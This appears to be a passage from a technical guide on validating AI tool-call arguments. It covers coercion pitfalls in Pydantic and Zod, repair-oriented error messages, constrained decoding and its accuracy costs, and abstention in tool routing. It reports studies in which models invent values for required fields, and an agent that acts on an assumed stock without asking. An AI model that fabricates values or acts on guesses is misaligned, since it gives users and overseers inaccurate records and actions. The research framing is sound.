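Later steps should use the converted values, not the original text. Momot and colleagues describe the Android "Master Key" bugs, in which the component that verified an app's signature and the component that installed the app interpreted the same package differently. An attacker could therefore install contents that the verifier had never checked. A similar problem arises if a gateway checks a tool call and the server behind it parses the text again. If the JSON contains `amount` twice, for example, one parser may keep the first value and the other the last.

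### Wrapper types and what JSON erases

`PartialRefund` is weaker than it looks, since any code in the program can write `PartialRefund(-500)`. *Names are not type safety* (King, 2020) discusses such wrappers, which give an existing type a new name. A programmer can represent a whole number from one to five as a type with five named cases, which has no way to represent six, or wrap an ordinary integer and provide a function that rejects anything outside the range. With the wrapper, the compiler can check only that the value inside is an integer, so code that unwraps it must again include a branch for impossible values.

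The wrapper also protects only if its constructor is guarded, so that nobody can create a value without passing the check. In one of King's Haskell examples, the programmer asks the compiler to generate a function that reads values of the type from text. This takes a few words of code and lets callers create values without the check. King says such holes are common, and advises programmers to keep the guarded code small and audit every change to it.

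The refund tool needs no check to keep full and partial refunds separate, because its types can't represent a refund that is both. The rule that the amount must be positive still has to be checked, and the best place to do that is the constructor of `PartialRefund`. The check then runs every time a partial refund is created, even by code that doesn't use the JSON schema.

King compares a well-guarded wrapper to a token that one module issues and only that module can redeem. The shop could make `find_order` the only function that creates a `CustomerOrder`, and have `plan_payment` accept nothing else. A programmer who later adds another way to request refunds would then have to call `find_order` first. In Python this depends on discipline, because Python doesn't enforce type annotations at runtime and programmers have to run a separate type checker.

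A wrapper type that doesn't validate its input only labels the value. An `OrderId` type that accepts any string can still stop a programmer from passing a customer ID where a function expects an order ID. But JSON represents both IDs as plain strings, so if the model puts customer number C-2207 in the `order_id` field, the server wraps it as an `OrderId`.

A validation library cannot recover information that the JSON never contained. Zod, a TypeScript library, lets a developer "brand" a parsed string as an order ID, but according to Zod's *Defining schemas*, the brand exists only for the compiler and does not affect the result at runtime. To check the string, the developer has to add a rule about its text, for example that order IDs start with "A-". That rule would catch a customer number passed as an order ID, but not the ID of the wrong order.

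### When conversion changes the meaning

Converting the arguments can also create errors. Many libraries coerce values, which means they convert them from the wrong type to the right one where they can. Pydantic, a widely used Python library, turns the text `"123"` into the number 123 by default, according to its *Strict Mode*. This is convenient for web addresses and configuration settings, where everything arrives as text.

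Suppose the shop expands to Germany, and a customer asks for a refund of 1.250 euros, which in German notation means one thousand two hundred and fifty. The model copies the amount as the text `"1.250"`. The tool's schema requires a number, so the server should reject the call. If the server converts the text to a number before checking it, it gets 1.25, and the customer receives one euro and twenty-five cents. The call passes the schema check with the wrong amount. It also passes the comparison with the payment, because 1.25 is less than the customer paid.

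The libraries differ in what they accept, and Pydantic's *Conversion Table* lists the conversions for each type. For arguments that arrive as JSON, the results are:

| Argument | Pydantic, default | Pydantic, strict | Zod, default | Zod, `z.coerce` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"1.250"` for a number | 1.25 | Error for `float`, but 1.25 for `Decimal` | Error | 1.25 |
| `"false"` for a boolean | false | Error | Error | true |
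| `"off"` for a boolean | false | Error | Error | true |

Even in strict mode, Pydantic accepts text for a `Decimal`, because JSON has no such type. Python programmers often store money as `Decimal` to avoid rounding errors, so a refund amount of `"1.250"` can get through. The refund function above prevents this by checking the raw arguments against a schema that requires `"type": "number"` before converting anything.

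According to a Zod reference hosted by Mintlify, `z.coerce.boolean()` turns the text `"false"` into true, because JavaScript treats any non-empty text as true. With the old refund schema, this coercion would have turned a model's `"full": "false"` into a full refund. Zod offers `z.stringbool()` for text like this.

By default, Zod removes unknown fields from the result and Pydantic ignores them, so the contradictory `{"kind": "full", "amount": 20}` would become a plain full refund with no sign of the mistake. Zod's `z.strictObject` raises an error instead, and Pydantic has a separate setting that forbids unknown fields. Zod's `.catch()` method replaces any invalid value with a fallback chosen by the developer, which is risky for any argument that affects what a tool does.

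Parsing can also produce the wrong date. By default, Pydantic accepts a number for a date and time and interprets it as seconds or milliseconds since the start of 1970. If a model writes 20261205 to mean 5 December 2026, the tool would receive a time in August 1970.

Coercing text to a number makes sense when the text has only one plausible meaning, such as `"10"` for the maximum number of search results. FastMCP, a Python library for building Model Context Protocol servers, coerces by default because some models send `"10"` where a tool expects 10. Its developers recommend this for most uses and offer `strict_input_validation=True` for servers that should reject such calls. Coercion is a poor choice for refunds, because accepting the call can leave a customer 1,248.75 euros short, while rejecting it only requires another attempt.

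Strictness has a limit here as well. If the model writes 1.250 without quotation marks, the value is a valid JSON number equal to 1.25, and no setting will reject it. The shop could require a whole number of cents, which would rule out 1.250 with or without quotation marks. But the model would then have to multiply by 100, and if it forgot, the refund would be a hundred times too small.

### Error messages for repair

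A strict server rejects more calls, so its error messages need to help the model correct them. An error should name the field, describe the expected form, and list the allowed values if there are only a few. Repeating the rejected value also helps. Pydantic's standard error includes the field, the expected type and the value it received. By default, Zod continues after a failed check where it can and reports several problems at once, which can save the model some attempts.

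For the German refund, the server could return:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "refund.amount: expected a number greater than 0, such as 1250.00, but got the text \"1.250\". No refund took place."
  }]
}
```

The last sentence tells the model that it can safely retry. The server can guarantee this only because it finishes every check before causing any effects.

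Unions need extra care because the model learns little from an error saying that the `refund` argument "matches none of the allowed schemas". The server should use the `kind` value to work out which variant the model intended and report, for example, that a partial refund lacks its amount. If `kind` itself is wrong, the error can list the allowed values, `full` and `partial`.

A rule may also depend on a fact the model doesn't have. The Model Context Protocol proposal therefore puts the current date in the flight-booking tool's error message. If only the customer has the missing fact, such as an address, the message should tell the agent to ask the customer for it.

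The Model Context Protocol has two ways to report a failure. Protocol errors cover requests that name an unknown tool or whose overall structure breaks the protocol. A model is less likely to be able to fix these errors, but applications may show them to it. Invalid arguments and broken business rules belong in an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true. The November 2025 revision classified invalid arguments this way (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the July 2026 revision kept that classification.

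### The funds-transfer demonstration

A demonstration for the Agentic AI Foundation shows the effect a specific error can have. In *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, Caldeira (2026) built two versions of a bank's `transfer_funds` tool around the same ledger. Transfers above 10,000 dollars need a compliance approval code. One version states this rule only in its description, while the other uses a condition in the schema to make the code a required field above that amount.

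Caldeira tested a transfer of 12,500 dollars, with the compliance approval code left out of the first call. With the loose schema, the ledger refused the call, and the agent received only the words "transfer rejected" and did not try again. With the strict schema, the server stopped the call before it reached the ledger and returned an error that named `compliance_approval_code` as a required property. The agent copied the code from the user's prompt and called the tool again, and the ledger recorded the transfer.

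The strict schema affected whether the agent could finish the task, but not safety, since the ledger rejected the illegal transfer in both versions. Even the effect on completion is weak evidence, because it comes from a single staged case. Caldeira deliberately withheld the code because a capable model often includes it the first time. The program that runs the agent also retries only after a schema error, so the agent had no chance to recover from "transfer rejected". The loose version could have returned a specific message without any change to its schema. The demonstration therefore supports returning specific error messages more than it supports moving rules into the schema, although a schema validator produces such messages without extra work.

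Caldeira recommends naming the field when the arguments are invalid and returning opaque errors for business refusals, such as insufficient funds, so that the agent knows when to stop. The protocol classifies business refusals as errors a model can act on, which seems better for the refund tool. If the error message explains that the amount exceeds the 80 dollars the customer paid, the agent can correct a typing error or explain the limit to the customer. The message can also state when retrying would be pointless.

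Caldeira also advises capping the number of retries and recording failed arguments, so that the agent cannot send the same call again. The agent must not invent an approval code to satisfy the schema. In the demonstration, the schema contained the only valid code, so any model could have copied it. Caldeira notes that a real bank would keep the code out of the schema and verify the approval on its own server.

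## Forcing the model's output to fit the schema

When a server rejects a malformed call, the model has to try again. Constrained decoding, which providers offer for tool arguments as strict mode, avoids this retry by blocking invalid tokens during generation.

### Blocking tokens step by step

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate program, the sampler, picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the sampler picks:

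1. Before the model starts writing, a compiler turns the schema into an automaton or a grammar, which can track whether a partly written text is still valid.
2. At each step, the decoder finds the tokens that could come next and still lead to a valid call.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.

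If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(t) = p(t) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(t) over all the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call Z the feasible mass. When Z is 0.98, the model was very likely to write something valid anyway, and blocking changes little. When Z is 0.02, the decoder has overruled nearly everything the model was likely to write.

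The allowed tokens change at every step. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema with a single field named `value`, where an opening brace is valid at the start but not after the model has written `{"val`.

An enum with two values shows the whole process. The weather tool in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* has a `unit` field that allows only `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. Suppose a user asks about San Francisco, and the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the unit. With invented probabilities, and leaving out shorter tokens such as `fa`, the next step could look like this:

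| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| `F` | 0.50 | 0 |
| `fahren` | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `cel` | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| `imperial` | 0.06 | 0 |
| `metric` | 0.04 | 0 |

Only `fahren` and `cel` can begin an allowed value, so Z is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. If the sampler picks `fahren`, the only valid continuation is `heit`, which the model would almost certainly have written anyway, so Z is close to 1. After that, only the closing quotation mark is valid.

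Blocking `F` and `imperial` raises the probability of Celsius, the wrong unit, from 14% to 25%. Both blocked values mean Fahrenheit, so the model had put 86% of its probability on the correct unit. But the decoder only compares spellings, so it doesn't add their probability to `fahrenheit`. A sampler that always takes the most likely token would still choose correctly here, but one that picks at random according to the probabilities would choose the wrong unit more often.

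Training a model to follow schemas reduces this problem by making the allowed tokens more likely before any others are blocked, but it does not guarantee that the output will match the schema. OpenAI reported in 2024 that, with training alone, a new model matched complicated schemas 93% of the time on OpenAI's own benchmark, and that adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

### Outlines and XGrammar

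The decoder needs a fast way to find the allowed tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two widely used open-source tools. Outlines turns the schema into a regular expression, a pattern for text, and then into a finite automaton. XGrammar uses a context-free grammar.

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a list of the symbols that lead from one state to another. For the temperature unit, one state would mean the model has written the opening quotation mark, and another would mean it has written `fahren`. A program can compute the allowed tokens for each state in advance and look them up during generation.

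A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, so it can track open brackets only to a fixed depth of nesting. Some schemas allow nesting to any depth, such as OpenAI's example of a web page component whose children are components of the same kind. A context-free grammar can describe such a page because its rules can refer to themselves. XGrammar runs its grammar on a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record everything opened and not yet closed. vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, has worked with both XGrammar and Outlines. Its developers found that Outlines was fairly fast for JSON but much slower with grammars, and that Outlines' grammar mode sometimes crashed the engine.

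The refund schema has a fixed depth, so either method can handle it, but an automaton can still become too large for some schemas. Dang and colleagues describe a function with fields `x1` to `xn` and `y1` to `yn`, where a call must include at least one complete pair. A deterministic automaton is in one state at a time, so it needs separate states for different combinations of fields written so far, and its size grows exponentially with the number of pairs. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several alternatives at once, so its size grows only linearly. For a grammar of database queries, the nondeterministic version had about 32,000 states, while the computer ran out of memory building the deterministic one.

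### What strict mode enforces

Providers limit the schemas they accept, partly because of this growth. The table compares the current rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies. The Bedrock rules come from AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*.

| Schema feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric bounds | Rejected | Enforced | Rejected |
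| String lengths | Rejected | Unclear | Rejected |
| Text patterns | Simple ones enforced | Enforced | Simple ones enforced |
| List lengths | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Enforced | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Recursion | Rejected | Enforced | Rejected |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | None, but a field can allow null | Up to 12 per schema |
| Fields with a union type | Up to 16 per request | Allowed below the top level | Up to 16 per schema |
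| Unknown fields | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them |

OpenAI's documentation is unclear about whether a schema can limit the length of a string. String length limits are missing from its list of supported features, but they appear in a list of features that only fine-tuned models (those a developer has trained further) lack. That second list also includes numeric bounds, patterns and limits on list length.

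The redesigned refund tool's schema requires an amount greater than zero. OpenAI enforces this bound, but Anthropic and Bedrock reject the schema with an error, so with those two the developer has to delete the bound and rely on the constructor of `PartialRefund` to catch a refund of minus 20 dollars. Some of Anthropic's code libraries can rewrite an unsupported schema into one the service accepts, but then a bound in the developer's code may have no effect while the model is writing. The Python library checks the response afterwards, while the Java library rejects the schema before sending it.

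Anthropic's flight-search example defines the number of passengers as an enum of the integers 1 to 10 because strict mode rejects the minimum and maximum keywords a developer would normally use. Strict mode does accept enums of numbers, so listing every allowed value enforces the same range. This is practical for passenger counts but not for refund amounts. Like any enum, the list also has no correct value for a case it omits, such as a party of twelve.

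Amazon Bedrock accepts the `default` keyword but does not enforce it. The default is only a hint to the model, so a developer who needs a particular value when a field is absent should fill it in with code.

The limits on unions conflict with the advice to replace flags with tagged unions. The refund tool has two union fields, so a request to Claude could include at most eight tools like it in strict mode. Anthropic says that the work of compiling a schema grows exponentially with unions, and that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. It recommends strict mode only for tools where a violation would cause real problems, and allows at most 20 strict tools per request. A shop that reaches these limits could keep strict mode for refunds and let the server validate calls to its search tools.

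### Exceptions to the guarantee

Strict mode guarantees a well-formed call only if the model finishes writing one. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response still has the ordinary success code, so the application has to check the `stop_reason` field to detect the refusal. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. With any of the three providers, a response that reaches the token limit ends in the middle of the JSON.

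Constrained decoding can lead to truncated output, because the decoder checks only that a valid ending exists, not that the model is likely to reach it. A model could keep opening valid brackets until it runs out of tokens. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, says failures become "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. In a function-calling test with a 128-token limit, Dang and colleagues found that ordinary token blocking produced valid JSON about 95% of the time.

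Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalization of enum values. If a schema allows "Conversation topic 3", Claude may write "Conversation Topic 3", and the response will not indicate a problem. Anthropic advises comparing enum values case-insensitively.

A tool server therefore still needs its own schema check, which also covers calls from clients that do not use strict mode.

### Costs in time

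The first request with a new schema has to wait while the provider compiles the schema. This can take about 90 seconds on Bedrock, and AWS recommends setting the application's timeout to at least 120 seconds. Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds. Both keep the compiled grammar for 24 hours, so later requests start quickly. Anthropic recompiles a schema when its structure changes, but not when a description is reworded. Sanders says OpenAI did not make strict mode the default partly because the initial delay is a nuisance for anyone prototyping or using a schema only once.

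The decoder also does some work at every token, which slows generation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested two open-weight models on vLLM and found that constrained JSON slowed them by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, less than the factor of two or more that Verma had expected. At a batch size of eight, for example, throughput fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B and from 1,121 to 1,063 for Llama-3.1-8B. Verma suggests that the slowdown is small because the engine now computes the allowed tokens while the model computes its probabilities, but did not measure this directly. Dang and colleagues measured a similar slowdown, by a factor of 1.08.

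### Costs in accuracy

Benchmarks such as JSONSchemaBench, which Geng and colleagues published in 2025, test how reliably decoders produce valid output. Whether valid output comes with worse answers is a separate question, and researchers disagree about the cause of the loss. A developer who turns on constrained decoding usually does two things at once, asking for JSON in the prompt and blocking everything else. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two by comparing free text, a prompt that asks for a format, and the same prompt with the format enforced. Verma and Reddy and colleagues made similar comparisons. The losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain:

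| Study | Test | Loss from asking | Further loss from enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | School maths in JSON, three models | −5.7 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 25.3 |
| Reddy and colleagues | Competition maths in JSON, six models | 0.2 to 5.2 | 9.4 to 27.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | Maths, science and logic in four formats, six models | 3.9 on average | 1.6 on average |

Verma and Reddy and colleagues blame the decoder, while Lee and colleagues blame the prompt. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the effect already appeared when the prompt only asked for the format.

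Averaging explains part of the difference. Lee and colleagues average over tasks and formats, including some on which enforcement did little and others on which it did more. In their results for competition maths in JSON alone, the prompt lowers the score by about 6.6 points and the decoder lowers it by another 4.3. The decoder's share is much larger there than in the combined results, but still far below what Reddy and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

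The rest may come from how much room the schema leaves for reasoning. A model that is only asked for JSON often ignores the request. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 55.7% of outputs had the right format without enforcement, compared with 92.2% with it. A model that ignores the format can reason in ordinary text and still get credit for the right answer. Enforcement prevents this, but the model can still reason first if the schema has a field for it before the answer, as the formats of Lee and colleagues do. The example schema that Reddy and colleagues print has only an `answer` field, so the model has to answer at once. The large losses would then come mostly from missing reasoning, not from the blocking itself. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the printed schema is an illustration and the benchmark runs may have used fuller ones.

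Other evidence from Lee and colleagues is consistent with this. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format made the output much shorter or much longer than free text. When they enforced an XML format, gpt-5.4-nano's maths score fell by 59 points, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers.

The effect of enforcement also depends on the model and the setup. Verma used the same schema throughout, but enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.2% of the school maths problems under Verma's constraint, but 80.9% when Reddy and colleagues constrained it on the same benchmark. That gap is too large for either figure to be a fixed property of the model.

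The loss is also easy to mismeasure. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text on a benchmark where it normally reaches about 92%, because its thinking mode was on and it reached the token limit before giving an answer. Anyone who accepted that score would have wrongly attributed a large loss to a change of format.

Most of these losses are probably larger than a current agent would see. In the study by Lee and colleagues, three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost at most two points on any task with enforced JSON and often gained. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calling, where the output has to fit the format to be correct. Filling in an order number takes little reasoning, and a model with a thinking mode can reason before it writes the JSON. Anthropic doesn't constrain that thinking.

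A model without a thinking mode can reason in a field of the tool call, but the reasoning can inform the decision only if the model writes that field first. OpenAI produces fields in schema order. Anthropic produces all required fields first, then optional ones, so an optional `explanation` field would come after the required refund decision it was meant to inform. Anthropic also warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field can trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

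### How local blocking distorts whole calls

Even when the schema leaves room for reasoning, blocking invalid tokens can distort the relative probabilities of valid calls, because the decoder adjusts one token at a time. The simplest way to get only valid calls is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely, discards every invalid call and tries again. This preserves the relative probabilities, so a valid call that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

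Token blocking does not preserve them. Its probability for a whole call x is

q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where p(x) is the model's own probability for the call and Z₁ to Zₙ are the feasible masses at each step. Different calls pass through different steps, so the decoder divides their probabilities by different numbers. A call gains the most if the model was unlikely to stay valid along the way.

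Suppose the model chooses a full refund 40% of the time and a partial one 60%. When it chooses a partial refund, it writes the amount as a number in a quarter of cases. In the rest, it writes text such as "20 dollars", which the schema forbids.

| Call | Model alone | Rejection sampling | Token blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Partial refund, amount as a number | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
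| Partial refund, amount as text | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The feasible mass at the amount is 0.25, so blocking makes the valid partial refund four times as likely. Researchers usually treat rejection sampling as the standard and any difference from it as bias, but which method is better depends on why the model went wrong. If the customer never mentioned an amount, the model's difficulty in producing a valid one is a sign that a partial refund was the wrong choice, and rejection sampling sensibly favours the full refund. If "20 dollars" was the right amount in the wrong notation, rejection sampling would turn many correct partial refunds into full ones.

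Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability the model gives to the tokens the schema allows. The distortion is zero when Z is 1 and grows as Z shrinks. JSON adds many steps where Z is small, because a model that would naturally begin with "The answer is" has to write a brace, a quotation mark and a field name instead. After each forced token, the model is continuing text it was unlikely to write, which can affect the value that follows. In their example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only the answer. With constrained decoding it returns 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. Z was close to zero for the first tokens and never rose above 0.53.

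Constrained decoding can also prevent a useful error. If the model wrote the German customer's amount as the text `"1.250"`, a strict server would reject the call with a helpful message. Under constrained decoding, the model cannot write the quotation mark. If it still copies the customer's notation, it writes the number `1.250`, and the call succeeds with the wrong amount.

### Drafts and tractable proposals

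Reddy and colleagues reduce the distortion with draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which raises the feasible mass before any blocking. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the structured output under the usual constraint with the draft in its context. Once the draft contains the answer 14, the model gives a high probability to JSON containing 14, so blocking changes little. A developer can also generate several drafts and keep the output with the highest overall feasible mass.

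Using a draft raised average accuracy across six models and four benchmarks to 43.5%, from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding. On school maths, a one-billion-parameter model improved from 15.2% to 39.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%. The draft also gives the model room to reason, so these gains do not measure how much damage the blocking did.

Lee and colleagues tested nearly the same remedy, although they attribute the problem to the prompt. They had the model answer in free text and then reformat its answer in a second request. This significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them for only two. Turning on the model's thinking mode improved results for 43 but worsened them for 11. The dispute about causes therefore matters less to developers than it seems, since both explanations support having the model reason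 first and format afterwards. This approach uses more tokens and takes longer.

Dang and colleagues instead change the decoder. Their first method blocks any token that would make it impossible to finish the call within the remaining token limit. This prevents endless brackets, and all the outputs in their function-calling test were valid. The method slowed generation by a factor of 1.10, barely more than ordinary blocking.

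Their second method also estimates how likely a valid ending is. The language model is too complex for an exact calculation, so they train a much simpler one, a hidden Markov model, to imitate it. They use this simpler model to calculate the probability that a text will end validly after each possible next token, and the decoder favours tokens that make a valid ending more likely. In the refund example, the decoder would lower the weight of a partial refund before the model committed to one. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) multiplies each token's probability by a similar estimate obtained by sampling.

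Dang and colleagues combine their methods with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several candidate outputs in parallel and repeatedly replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones. With 16 candidates, 71.6% of function calls were correct with the second method, compared with 69.7% with ordinary blocking. This suggests that getting closer to rejection sampling helped on this test, but a gain of about two percentage points is small given that the second method slowed generation by 3.1 to 10.2 times, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

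As far as Dang and colleagues know, the common open-source tools and OpenAI's service use ordinary token blocking. A developer who relies on a provider's strict mode cannot replace the decoder, but can let the model think before it writes the call. Verma recommends testing the intended model on the intended schema with and without enforcement. If enforcement makes the model perform much worse, he recommends asking for the format without enforcing it. The server's own check would then have to catch malformed calls to a tool that moves money.

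## Leaving the model a valid way to decline

Some calls are malformed because the schema has no option for the right answer. When a server rejects such a call, the error reveals the missing option. Constrained decoding instead forces the model to choose one of the available options, and nothing in the finished call shows that the right one was missing.

### A currency missing from the list

Suppose the shop adds a required `currency` field to the refund tool, with an enum that allows `USD` and `EUR`. The shop then starts selling in Britain, nobody updates the enum, and a customer asks for 20 pounds back. With invented probabilities, and treating each currency code as one token, the next step could look like this:

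| Currency | Model's probability | Result without blocking | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GBP` | 0.70 | Server rejects the call | 0 |
| `USD` | 0.20 | Wrong refund | 0.67 |
| `EUR` | 0.10 | Wrong refund | 0.33 |

Without constrained decoding, the server rejects the call 70% of the time. With it, the decoder divides the two remaining probabilities by the feasible mass of 0.3, so every call is well formed but wrong. Later checks are unlikely to catch the error, because the amount is positive and no larger than the payment. Unless a check also compares the currencies, the customer receives 20 dollars instead of 20 pounds.

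In the Fahrenheit example, the blocked tokens were other spellings of an allowed value, so the model could still write a correct call. Here no correct call exists. The low feasible mass was a sign of this, but it does not appear in the finished call.

Rejecting the call only partly solves the problem, because an error that lists `USD` and `EUR` may lead the model to retry with `USD`. The message should also explain that the tool cannot refund other currencies and that the agent should pass the request to a person.

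### Invented values in required fields

A required field creates the same problem when the model does not know the value. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models make up a value in this situation. Thirteen models received a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and had to describe the public reaction. Only the answer format varied: prose, JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, or JSON with required fields and no such option.

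| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with an escape value | Invented with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a schema can cause a model to invent a reaction, since it almost always admitted in prose that it had no replies to go on. The schema could not increase invention much in most of the other models, because Sonnet and eight of the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers.

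Haiku and Opus scored low when fields were required, mainly because they broke the format and explained in prose why they could not fill it in. They could do this because Usman asked for JSON but did not enforce it. Strict mode would normally block such an explanation, and Usman did not test how the models behave when it is blocked.

With required fields, telling models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six models tested, although Usman ran only ten trials per model. In an earlier version of the test, the same instruction had reduced invention in prose from 39% to 4%.

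A field's type also matters. In a second test, a support ticket recorded a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled the required sentiment enum with an invented value in all 20 trials, such as "frustrated" for a customer with a high-priority ticket. It never invented the required quotation, because that field was a string and could hold the words "no quote available".

Replacing strings with enums can hide the fact that a value is missing. If the model writes "not provided" in a free-text `address` field, the email fails and someone can find out why. A pattern that accepts only valid email addresses would block those words and leave the model to make up a plausible address. A guessed enum value is even harder to notice, because it looks the same as a correct one.

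Some developers even ask models to invent values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, uses a prompt that tells models to fill a required enum field with the first allowed value if they cannot determine the right one, unless the schema gives a default. A refund tool that followed this rule would record an unexplained return as `damaged`, the first value in its list of reasons. For strings, the prompt uses the placeholder `#`, which a program can easily detect.

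Models invent arguments when they take actions as well as when they report. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The agent assumed the user meant Apple and added it. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added that stock but left Apple on the list.

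Acting without necessary information is fairly common among agent failures. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs of a GPT-5-mini agent on each of two benchmarks. The agent had acted before obtaining the information it needed in 8 of the 30 failures on household tasks and 11 of the 30 on tasks in everyday apps. Unlike Usman's comparison, these figures do not isolate the effect of a schema.

### When "None" is on the list

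The list of available tools can also work as an enum. Some systems use a small model as a router that reads a request and picks a tool, and they constrain its answer to the tool names. The router also has to call no tool when none is appropriate. It cannot do this unless the list includes an option such as "None", and even then the model may not choose it.

Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools. Each request appeared once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable ones. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool fitted, and it was identical in three conditions:

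- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens, with room to explain its answer.
- **Short:** the model wrote freely, but generation stopped at the end of the first line.
- **Enum:** the model had one line, and the decoder allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

Lee ran three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the requests in English and Korean. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first three columns of figures cover requests with no suitable tool, and the last covers requests with a suitable tool.

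| Model and language | Abstention: free to short | Abstention: short to enum | Abstention: free to enum | Tool selection: free to enum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

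In the worst case, the smallest model's accuracy on English requests without a suitable tool fell from 65.0% to 35.5%, although "None" was always an allowed answer. Tool selection improved in every row.

A grammar restricts which tokens the model can produce and also determines where the answer ends, so a test has to measure the two effects separately. In the second row, cutting the smallest model's Korean answers off after one line lowered abstention accuracy by 20 points, and adding the enum recovered 19.5. Comparing only free text with the enum would have shown a change of half a point and suggested that constraining the output did almost nothing.

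The 4B model's gain in tool selection also overstates the enum's benefit. Without the enum, the model often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong. Stopping its answers at the first line accounted for 54 of the 60 points it gained in English, so a developer could get most of that gain without an enum.

Lee found that, compared with the short answers, the enum turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer before, and none had been a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected for its wording. The enum therefore mostly made unreadable output readable. However, the reported accuracies imply that it also turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into wrong answers.

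With the enum, each of those wrong answers names an unsuitable tool, so a server would accept it, whereas an unreadable answer would have caused an error. For the two smaller models, the share of answers that named a tool when none was suitable was 17 to 24 percentage points higher in the enum condition than in the free condition.

If requests with and without a suitable tool are equally common, the enum raises overall accuracy by 7.7 points on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary call does.

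These results may not carry over to larger models. Lee also used raw text prompts instead of the chat format that deployed models normally use, and the benchmark always listed the suitable tool first. The prompts without a suitable tool included two examples answered "None", which probably raised abstention in all three conditions. Each request used the same prompt in every condition, so these quirks affect the accuracy within each condition more than they affect the differences between conditions.

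An earlier study found a similar trade-off, but not for every model. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, present PA-Tool, a method that replaces tool names with ones the model itself tends to produce. As a comparison, they also tested an enum of tool names that included "None". On one benchmark, the enum raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1%, mainly by eliminating format errors. On MetaTool, they measured reliability, the share of requests without a suitable tool that the model correctly declined:

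| Model | Reliability without the enum | Reliability with the enum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 43.6% | 72.3% |

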